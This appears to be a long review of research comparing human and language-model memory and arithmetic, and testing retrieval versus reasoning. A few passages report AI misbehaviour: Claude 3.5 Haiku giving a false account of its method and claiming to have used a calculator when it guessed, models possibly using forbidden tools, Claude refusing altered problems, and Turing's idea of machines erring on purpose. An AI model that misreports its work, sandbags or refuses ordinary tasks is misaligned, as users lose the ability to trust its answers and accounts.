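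Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on 50 series of 24 letters at each level from 1-back to 3-back. They took a d′ of about 1 as the sign of a capacity limit, and the model's d′ fell to that level at 3-back. The limit stayed at around three when they told the model whether each answer was right or asked it to think step by step. They concluded that the model's working memory limit was strikingly similar to that of humans. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

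A model might also fail because it is doing a different task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, checked this by having each model name the earlier letter it was comparing against. On the 2-back test, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 named the right letter only 9 percent of the time, because it was consistently doing 1-back. If a person did this, the experimenter would assume they had misunderstood the instructions.

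Moderately capable models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start on the right task and drift to an easier one. When Hu and Lewis filled the earlier answers of one such model, Gemma 2 27B, with 1-back errors, it went on to give more 1-back answers. A model's past answers are part of its context, so a few mistakes can lead to many more.

The best model in Hu and Lewis's study, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 percent of the time at 2-back and 93 percent at 3-back. At 10-back it was right 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent after worked examples of increasing difficulty. Its plain accuracy at 10-back without these examples was also 72 percent, but a model that always answered "different" would score 67 percent. Hu and Lewis showed that misunderstanding the task explains a good part of the supposed memory limit, but it can't easily explain why a model that clearly understood the task still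 got steadily worse as N grew.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that the basic design of these networks does not cause their working memory failures. They trained a two-layer network to do working memory tasks perfectly, while much larger models trained on ordinary text still failed. The larger models mixed several items together in their internal representations and had to suppress the irrelevant ones to get the right answer, rather than simply copying the item they needed.

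In October 2026, Dongyu Gong, the lead author of the ChatGPT study, published *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), which covers 15 models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. To keep errors from accumulating, Gong showed the models the correct answers to all earlier letters. Gong also checked whether the models had drifted to a different N. Their answers fitted another N best in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or higher. Performance still fell as N rose, from a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models accepted a median of 79 percent of lures one place away from the target, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

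These errors had two possible explanations. Attention might be too imprecise and land on the letter next to the right one, as Gong and a colleague had proposed in 2024 for very small networks. Or attention might find the right letter, but other recent letters might interfere when the model uses that letter to decide. Both explanations predict mistakes on lures, so the test scores can't distinguish them.

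Gong therefore examined the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that assign weights to earlier text. When a model missed a match, the most important heads had put their weight somewhere other than the target in only 16 percent of cases at 2-back, and in 7 to 8 percent at 3-back and 4-back. In the remaining cases, they had put their weight on the target, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

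Lures were different, because the heads search for the current letter and a lure contains that letter. On nearly all lure errors, a neighboring position, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target. The models had still computed where the letter was, but they barely used this information. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell matches from lures using a model's internal activity. Given one match and one lure at 2-back, the classifier ranked them correctly almost every time, while the model's own preference did so only 63 percent of the time.

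Gong then changed the models' internal activity to test what was causing the errors.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the information about which letter each non-target item was | +0.60 |
| Remove random information of the same dimension instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter instead | −1.54 |
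| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Blurring the competing letters improved d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N that Gong analyzed. For the largest model, it raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. This is strong evidence that interference causes many of the errors, since removing other information of the same dimension had no effect. Blurring isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target to avoid blurring it.

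It's less certain how far the explanation extends. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and individual heads mattered less as models grew, though removing interference helped more. Wang and colleagues found that their models, including ones with only 8 billion parameters, scored near the ceiling from 1-back to 3-back, so how experimenters present the task probably matters a great deal too.

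### Retrieval from long texts

Interference matters outside the laboratory because documents often contain several versions of the same fact. A hospital record may list a patient's blood pressure fifty times, when a nurse may want only the latest reading. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests language models on this problem. A model reads a stream of text that repeatedly updates the values of 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform", and then has to give the latest value for each.

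Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so the first few reduced it most. At 400 updates per category, nearly all of the medium-sized models gave no correct answers, while the largest remained fairly accurate. Accuracy fell in the same way when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant and increased only the number of competing values, so the usual explanation for such failures, that the text has become too long, cannot account for that decline. Telling the model to forget the earlier values helped very little. Old information also impairs human recall, but in earlier experiments recall stopped getting much worse after a certain point, apparently because people can detach an outdated value before they take in a new one.

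Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, the models answered about 94 percent of both questions correctly. With 300, they recalled 25 percent of the first values and 3 percent of the latest. All 39 models recalled first values better overall. In comparable experiments on people, new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than old information disrupts memory of new, although the result depends on the experiment's design.

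Most of the errors were confusions about order. When models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56 percent of the time and a value that was not in the stream 0.2 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, ranked first of the 39 models on first values but 35th on latest ones. Models with longer context windows were no better at retrieving the first value. Chattaraj and Raj compared the models with people in older experiments and did not test people on their streams, the longest of which had 13,800 entries. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on latest values as on first ones, so the problem may not be permanent.

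People and models were much closer when asked about the order of events in a novel. For *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 members of a reading website who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the previous 30 days. Each saw pairs of 50-word passages and said which came first in the book. Two Llama 3.1 models answered the same questions with the whole book in their context windows.

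Readers and models both did little better than chance when the passages were close together, and both improved as the distance grew. The smaller model's results were statistically indistinguishable from the readers', and the larger model did clearly better than the readers only for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. If one thinks of the context window as a page to look things up on, this is a poor result for the models, because they had every word available, whereas the readers relied on memories that were days or weeks old.

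To test whether the models were working out the order from the plot, Pink and colleagues shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well as before. The researchers also found a single attention head that recovered a sort of time stamp for each passage, and changing its activity affected the models' answers. People may use something similar, or they may infer the order from the plot, reasoning that the murder must come before the inquest. The researchers couldn't run the shuffling test on people because nobody would read an entire shuffled novel.

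### Differences of amount and of kind

Some of these are differences of degree. People and models both do worse as similar items accumulate, and a larger or better-trained model can often handle more of them before it fails. The gap in digit span, seven digits for people against 50 or more for models, comes from a difference in kind, though it looks like one of degree. A person has to keep the digits active in memory after they disappear, while a model still has access to them as it answers. A person who could look back at the card could repeat every digit on it.

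People and language models also differ in kind in what they retain after a test. Standing's participants recognized thousands of pictures after one look at each, because seeing a picture changed their brains. A model's parameters stay fixed while it reads, so on its own it retains nothing of the text. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities, based on a psychological theory of human abilities, with up to 10 points for each. GPT-4 scored 27 points and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. They regard very long context windows as a workaround for this weakness. The scores are a year old and both models have successors, so the results don't show what the best current systems can do, especially with external memory.

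Making the same errors doesn't prove that people and models work the same way. The best evidence that they do comes from looking inside the models. Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* that certain attention heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and use what followed it, resemble a well-known mathematical model of human episodic memory in both behavior and mechanism. Gong also points out that interference is a leading explanation of working memory limits in people. But these are comparisons with theories of human memory, which might be wrong.

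N-back scores alone can't show whether mistakes on lures come from imprecise attention or interference, since both would produce the same mistakes. Gong could tell the two apart only by changing the models' internal activity, and experimenters can't selectively blur the competing letters in a person's memory.

Wang and colleagues tried to make models forget like people, either by reminding them that human memory is limited or by making them answer from at most four short notes. Both methods brought some models' digit spans closer to the human average, but the models' wrong answers still differed from people's. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the reminded models. Those models often repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which is unusual for people. The models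 with notes tended to cut the sequence short. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71 percent of the time for people, 56 percent for the reminded models and 94 percent for those with notes.

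## Experiments on calculation in people and language models

In a sample dialogue for the imitation game, Turing has the questioner ask a hidden player to add 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A person would make this mistake by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column, which comes to 12, and so getting 6 instead of 7 in the hundreds column. Turing doesn't comment on the wrong answer, so it may be his own slip, but it fits a later passage in the paper. There he considers the idea that people could recognize a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. He also says that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate.

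Contrary to this expectation, language models make arithmetic mistakes that nobody programmed. Turing wrote of an "error of functioning" when a fault makes a machine depart from its design, and of an "error of conclusion" when a machine types something false, which can happen even if every part works. A language model that answers 105621 is making an error of conclusion, since the processor running it has normally worked as designed. Turing expected occasional errors from any machine that drew general conclusions from examples, and language models learn arithmetic largely from examples.

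### How people calculate

People answer 2 + 3 faster and more accurately than 8 + 7. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect. In *The arithmetic problem size effect in children*, children took 1.13 seconds on average for small single-digit additions and 1.71 seconds for large ones, and their error rate rose from about 3 to 8 percent.

Counting explains the effect well in young children. They usually start by counting everything on their fingers. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* describes a shortcut they discover later, in which they add 3 and 5 by starting at 5 and counting up three more. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts a classic study by Groen and Parkman, who found that first graders' response times depended mainly on the smaller number. Each unit of that number added about 410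 milliseconds, so 3 + 5 would take roughly 1.2 seconds of counting. In adults, each unit added only about 20 milliseconds, which would mean counting fifty numbers per second. That seemed impossible, so Groen and Parkman concluded that adults retrieve the answer from memory.

According to what became the standard view, a child who works out 2 + 3 often enough comes to associate the problem with its answer. After the age of 10, most children say they no longer count to add. Some researchers think people store only half of the addition table, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer.

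In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue instead that adults still solve very small additions by counting, but so fast that they don't notice. They propose that adults scan along something like a mental number line, which they can do only when both numbers are 4 or less, because attention can hold only about four items at once. If they are right, response times should rise with the size of the numbers up to 4 and then level off. In the data they rely on, times for problems such as 3 + 1 rose by 28 milliseconds per unit up to 4 and by 7 milliseconds per unit above that. Among other problems with sums from 7 to 10, times did not rise at all.

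Chen and Campbell, who defend retrieval, argued in 2018 that the boundary at 4 is not real. They left out sums of 10, which people find unusually easy, and sums of 9, which they thought might benefit from being next to 10. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that sums of 11 are also next to 10, yet people were much slower on them. They add that if large sums are slow because similar stored facts interfere with each other, the effect should appear across all small sums and not stop at 4.

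The counting theory fits these response times better, but the argument depends on differences of a few hundredths of a second and on which problems researchers leave out. Brain imaging gives the theory some further support. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* found that as children grow older, a region of the parietal cortex responds more strongly to changes in the size of very small additions. If children were replacing counting with retrieval, one would expect this response to fade instead. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* concludes that researchers have no consensus on addition.

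Almost everyone agrees that people solve larger problems by following a procedure and retrieving small facts along the way. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication* reports three experiments in which people multiplied larger numbers. They did worse when the digits of the problem appeared in many single-digit multiplication facts, apparently because those facts came to mind and interfered. Two of the experiments compared problems with and without a carry, and the slowdown appeared in both kinds of problem. This resembles the way similar items interfere with each other in memory, in both people and language models.

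Difficulty also depends on how numbers fit into the decimal system. *Decade effects in mental addition* timed 3,128 individual additions by people summing lists of numbers. They were fast when a number brought the total to a multiple of ten, and fastest on the next step. For example, someone who has reached 36 can quickly add 4 to get 40, and then add 7 even more quickly.

Expert calculators can go much further. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes G.M., a German competitor who had competed for more than 25 years and won the gold medal for mental calculation at the Mind Sports Olympiad 11 times. According to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, earlier studies attributed such abilities to a larger working memory for material in the expert's own field, which is also how memory athletes seem to memorize cards. *Abacus in the Brain* explains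 that skilled abacus users instead learn to calculate on an imagined abacus, and that experts often handle numbers of more than ten digits this way.

Both ordinary people and experts make mistakes in calculation, usually because they slip while carrying out a procedure that would have given every digit correctly. Someone who forgets a carry can find the mistake by going over the steps again.

### Answers that models give immediately

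Models do much worse when they have to answer immediately. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models of 2025 on 500 problems per operation. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many included decimals. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits all matched. The researchers told the models not to use calculators or code. They ran several models twice, once with as little reasoning as possible and once with a large reasoning allowance.

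| Operation | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, maximal reasoning | Tokens used by GPT-5, maximal | GPT OSS 120B, maximal reasoning | Tokens used by GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 | 89.4% | 708 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 | 45.4% | 3,133 |
| Mean of a short list | 33.2% | 73.8% | 3,613 | 71.2% | 446 |
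| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 | 12.6% | 2,056 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 | 13.4% | 2,815 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 produced only about 21 tokens per problem, hardly more than the answer. The other models showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at quick addition, getting 82.2 percent right, but it got only 20.6 percent of multiplications right. Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning mode, got 50 percent of additions and 15.6 percent of multiplications right.

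Kreitner and colleagues also measured how close each answer was to the correct product. GPT-5's quick multiplications were on average about as accurate as a 15-digit answer whose first four or five digits are right. The wrong answers were therefore not random, and the model was evidently calculating something closer to an estimate than to an exact product.

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day looked more closely at such errors in five small open models. They used 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit and including every possible pair of numbers with up to two digits. The models had to complete a prompt such as "47 × 86 =" within ten tokens, so they had no room to write out their working. Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, got 66.6 percent right on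 problems up to two-digit by two-digit, but only 26.5 percent on three-digit by three-digit problems. Gemma 4 E2B fell from 40 percent on pairs of two-digit numbers to 0.8 percent on three-digit by four-digit problems.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. Such small errors are harder to catch because people often check a product by rounding the numbers and estimating, which doesn't reveal an error of 1 percent.

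When the same small model got the tens digit wrong, its answer was usually still even if the right digit was even, or odd if it was odd. This was true of 92.7 percent of its 3,542 wrong tens digits. Chance would give about 44 percent, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match the right one in this way. For 47 × 86, which is 4,042, the model would therefore be much more likely to answer 4,062 than 4,052. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (about 70 and 68 percent) and did not appear in Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 4 E2B, so it is not a general feature of how language models do arithmetic.

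Addition produces a different kind of error. Bolton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, who proposed that a model computes each carry as an approximate quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number. For example, in 2,445 + 3,554 = 5,999, every column to the right of the thousands adds up to 9, so the approximate carry into the thousands column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009, or 0.999. This rounds down to 0, so nothing carries. A little noise can push it above 1, and the model then answers 6,999. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster in cases like this, where the approximate carry is just below 1.

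This explanation did not work for multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit pairs, it predicted them worse than a constant error rate did. They suspect that multiplication mixes too many partial products for the pattern to show, though problems with more carries were generally harder. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 percent of the wrong digits were off by one, the same kind of error as in Turing's dialogue.

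### What written reasoning adds, and what it costs

Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication from 14.2 to 97.8 percent. Writing out its working lets the model split a large product into small ones, which it usually gets right, so the improvement probably doesn't require a new ability.

Kreitner and colleagues say that models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. This fits GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on the harder operations, but the paper's own measurements vary a great deal. GPT-5 averaged fewer than 4,000 tokens per addition, and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from the same company, got 87.2 percent of multiplications right with 1,820. Some of this working is unavoidable, since multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method requires 225 single-digit products. But the models use far more computation than a computer needs. A network with 8 billion parameters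 performs about 16 billion operations per token, or 80 trillion in 5,000 tokens, while the processor it runs on could multiply the two numbers directly with a few instructions.

Kreitner and colleagues could not see what the closed models did before answering, and some may have used tools despite the instructions. The researchers therefore treat these models' scores as upper limits. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones do better.

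Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak tested some of these newer models in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (April 2026). They measured each problem's difficulty by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 has four digits, all nonzero, so its load is 16. Multiplying two four-digit numbers usually has a load of 64, but 4,000 × 3,000 has a load of only 16, which makes sense because one really only has to multiply 4 by 3.

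GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50 percent accuracy at a load of about 53, slightly above the load of three-digit by four-digit multiplication. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50 percent at about 69 and 70, between the loads of four-digit by four-digit and four-digit by five-digit multiplication. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, which covers five-digit by five-digit multiplication. When Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems, it began to fail at a load of about 360, on problems such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. It also used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took more than an hour on each set of problems that the others finished in minutes.

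The models also received the same problems as images and, where possible, as recordings. In separate checks, they read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so most of their mistakes must have come from calculation.

A small chance of error at each step can explain much of the decline. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, a 10-step calculation is right about 90 percent of the time, and a 100-step calculation only about 37 percent. People face the same problem, but they can go back and check a step, as can a reasoning model with enough tokens. On this account, reasoning lets a model do longer calculations before it starts to fail, but the model still falls short of exact calculation.

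Poor arithmetic is weak evidence that a model is bad at mathematics. Bolton and colleagues point out that language models have helped settle open research problems, which mostly depend on finding an argument rather than multiplying large numbers. Similarly, a mathematician can make mistakes in long division and still be good at mathematics.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Researchers have also looked inside models to see how they produce an immediate answer, and Bolton and colleagues summarize several of these studies. One from 2024 found that models represent numbers with Fourier features, which are waves that repeat at regular intervals. Low-frequency waves carried the rough size of the answer, and high-frequency waves carried remainders, such as what is left after dividing by 10. The study covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Phi-2, with some further evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

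A clock is a good way to picture this. Imagine a dial with ten positions instead of twelve. The number 36 goes around three times and stops at 6, so the dial shows only the last digit. In general, a wave with period T places a number n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

on a circle. To add two numbers on a dial, one adds their angles. On the dial with ten positions, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The sum therefore ends in 5, and no carrying was necessary.

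One dial is not enough to add reliably. On a dial with 100 positions, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise can turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with ten positions, they are 36 degrees apart, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit. A network that uses both dials can get the approximate size of the sum from the first and its last digit from the second.

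Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models do something like this with numbers from 0 to 99. They found that three medium-sized models, including GPT-J, represent each number by several such circles and a straight line along which position increases with the number. A circle stretched along a line forms a helix, the shape of a spring. When the researchers replaced the models' internal activity with the position on a fitted helix, much of that activity's effect on the answer remained, so the models do use the helix to produce the answer. The models combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum. The researchers did not establish exactly how, though adding the angles is the obvious candidate.

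Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that when numbers are encoded as waves, one can add two numbers by combining each wave only with its counterpart. To multiply them, each wave of the result must draw on many waves of both numbers, which amounts to long multiplication. The proof covers number codes designed by engineers, and models may learn different ones, but it offers a plausible reason why models that add fairly well multiply so badly.

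Bolton and colleagues suggest that waves might also explain why Qwen3.5-2B keeps tens digits even or odd, since a wave that repeats every two units distinguishes even from odd. But such a wave shows only whether the whole number is even, which depends on the last digit. To explain the tens digit, they would also have to assume that the model has either a wave that repeats every 20 units or a separate representation of each digit. Some evidence suggests that models process digits separately, but Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so they could not tell whether Qwen3.5-2B does.

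### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers 36 + 59. They found that the model uses two paths at the same time. On one, it combines something near 36 with something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. On the other, it combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5, apparently from a memorized table of one-digit sums. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

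The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the tracing showed the same two paths as before and no sign of the carry. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add by being trained to predict the right digits, and nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its method.

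People may also misdescribe how they do very small sums. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, an adult who claims to remember that 2 + 3 is 5 has actually counted. But a person who says they carried the 1 in a sum on paper can point to the 1, and a reasoning model's written steps are often part of how it gets its answer. The mismatch between explanation and method is a problem mainly when a model answers at once and explains afterwards.

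Some of the internal features in the last-digit path were also active without a plus sign, when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the features determine the year's last digit. The example also shows some flexible competence, because the model had to infer from the citation that addition was needed.

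### Whether the accounts conflict

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues gave an account that seems at first to contradict the helix. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they argued that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover part of the problem. Individual neurons respond to particular patterns. One might respond to answers between 150 and 180 and another to answers ending in 5, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit. No neuron is reliable alone, but the right answer usually gets the most support overall. The researchers found that these neurons accounted for most of the accuracy of the models they studied.

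Much of the disagreement arises because the studies describe different parts of the process. Waves and helices describe how a model represents numbers, the heuristics describe what single neurons do with those representations, and the two paths in Claude describe how groups of features combine. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten units, as a wave does. The rule "near 92" could likewise come from a wave with a long period. The helix and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J, so one model can apparently fit both descriptions.

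Researchers still disagree about how general the method is. Adding angles works equally well for every pair of numbers, so a model that did only this should fail mainly through noise. If a model instead relied on a collection of partial rules, it should fail on any problems that too few of them cover. Partial rules would also fit experiments in which removing the weights a model uses for memorized text damaged its arithmetic. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from short sums, and nobody has shown that the largest current models work the same way.

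Neural networks can learn a more reliable procedure. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network only on six-digit addition. It became accurate, and they worked out the procedure it had learned. They then copied the small network into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction, and the larger network used the copied parts for both operations. Kreitner and colleagues found that the way numbers enter the model also matters. Ordinary models read a long number as several tokens of one to three digits each. When the researchers instead turned each number into a single token made of the bits a computer would use for it, a model with only 117 million parameters learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. General-purpose models are bad at immediate arithmetic at least partly because their developers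 train them to predict all kinds of text, in which long multiplications are rare.

### Where exact answers come from in a deployed system

None of the three studies of model accuracy let the models use a calculator or run code, but developers commonly provide one or the other. Ordinary software then works out the digits, rather than the waves and heuristics inside the model.

Code can still give a wrong answer. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of using the programming language Python to calculate the mean of 10¹⁴, 10⁻⁵ and −10¹⁴. The large numbers cancel, so the correct mean is a third of 10⁻⁵. Python returns 0 because its standard format for decimals keeps only about 15 to 17 digits, so the small number is lost when it is added to the large one. The software worked as designed, but the person or model that wrote the program should have chosen a more precise format.

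Kreitner and colleagues also object that a model using a tool has to identify when a calculation is needed, set it up correctly and wait for the result, and that it can make mistakes or lose time at each step. They call tools and long reasoning "crutches" and would prefer models that calculate well internally. These errors and delays matter in science and engineering, where one problem may require thousands of calculations. A tool that always works is good enough for someone who only wants to know what 47 × 86 is.

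A model may also write that it used a calculator when it had none. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem requiring the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but the tracing suggested that it had guessed. Users can rely on the software's exactness only if the software ran, so they need to check the system's record of what ran rather than the model's account.

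In a deployed system, an exact answer usually comes from the same kind of procedure that a pocket calculator follows. Long written reasoning can often produce the right digits too, but it takes much more computation and doesn't guarantee them. The language model also chooses the calculation, which no calculator does. For example, given the sizes of a floor and its tiles, it can work out that the question calls for 47 × 86.

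## Experiments that separate retrieval from reasoning

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but Weil had mistaken retrieval for reasoning.

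When a language model answers correctly, it is easy to mistake recall for reasoning. Researchers normally check whether a program has learned a rule by testing it on examples they kept out of its training. This is hard with language models, since their training text already contains many published tests. Deleting exact copies isn't enough, because reworded copies can raise a model's score too. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since a model can choose the right method and then make an error in the final calculation.

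### Changing a known problem

One way to detect a memorized answer is to change the problem slightly and ask again. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that developers long used to compare models. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. Scores tended to fall more for the models most likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K, and very little for the leading models of the time.

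Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic the same year. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers (*LPDS*, 2026). A problem in which Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils might become one in which Omar buys 5 boxes of 17. A model that knows the method should do about equally well on both, but models often did worse on the new versions. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that some of their success on the original problems came from memorization.

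Other explanations are possible. New numbers can make the sums harder, and *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites work in which models given new numbers often failed at the arithmetic itself. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, notes that strict rules about answer format may lower some models' scores.

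Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted these five from the total. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. These models had apparently learned to use every number in a word problem. This is a failure of flexible competence, but a model could fail this way without having memorized any answers.

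The particular wrong answer a model gives can help show whether it was recalling or reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that starts with problems a model can solve without writing any steps, then changes one number in each. Suppose Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils in the original problem and 4 boxes in the new one. If the model still answers 36, it is probably recalling the old answer. If it answers 47 instead of 48, it has responded to the change but miscalculated.

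By late 2025, some models had come to do about as well on GSM-Symbolic as on GSM8K. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports about 90 percent on both for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B. Smaller models still had a gap between the two. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got 52.9 percent of GSM-Symbolic right. This rose to 70.7 percent after training on worked solutions, and to 79.6 percent after training that focused on how the quantities in a problem are related. The paper attributes the second improvement to less reliance on memorized patterns. That may be right, but a model that simply got better at math would also improve, so the gap between scores on the original and changed problems is better evidence than the GSM-Symbolic score alone.

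Some newer tests change a problem's wording or formatting but keep the arithmetic the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaced characters' names or wrote "5 dollars" instead of "$5", and three widely used models changed their answers on 28.8 to 45.1 percent of problems. Changing how numbers were written disrupted the models more than changing the names. Harder arithmetic cannot explain the changed answers. The models may have relied on familiar wording, or the different tokens may have disturbed an already unreliable calculation.

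The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, a difficult American high school math competition. Leading models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems, which tells us little about its memory or reasoning. Open models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average. So memorized answers probably don't explain the strongest models' good scores on problems like these. But solving an altered problem shows only that a model doesn't need the old answer, not what it used from its training instead.

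### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that had made a model's answers more likely. The obvious experiment is to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answers change, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. The researchers instead estimated the result with a method called influence functions:

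influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of its answer, and L for its prediction error on the document. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient ∇f shows which parameter changes would make the answer more likely. H describes how the error curves around the trained parameters, and so how far one extra document could move them. The influence is positive if training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. Ruis and colleagues checked the method by removing influential documents from a smaller set of training data and training again. Accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed random documents.

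They applied it to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is tallest, and 40 simple math questions, for which it wrote out its steps. The math questions involved arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation.

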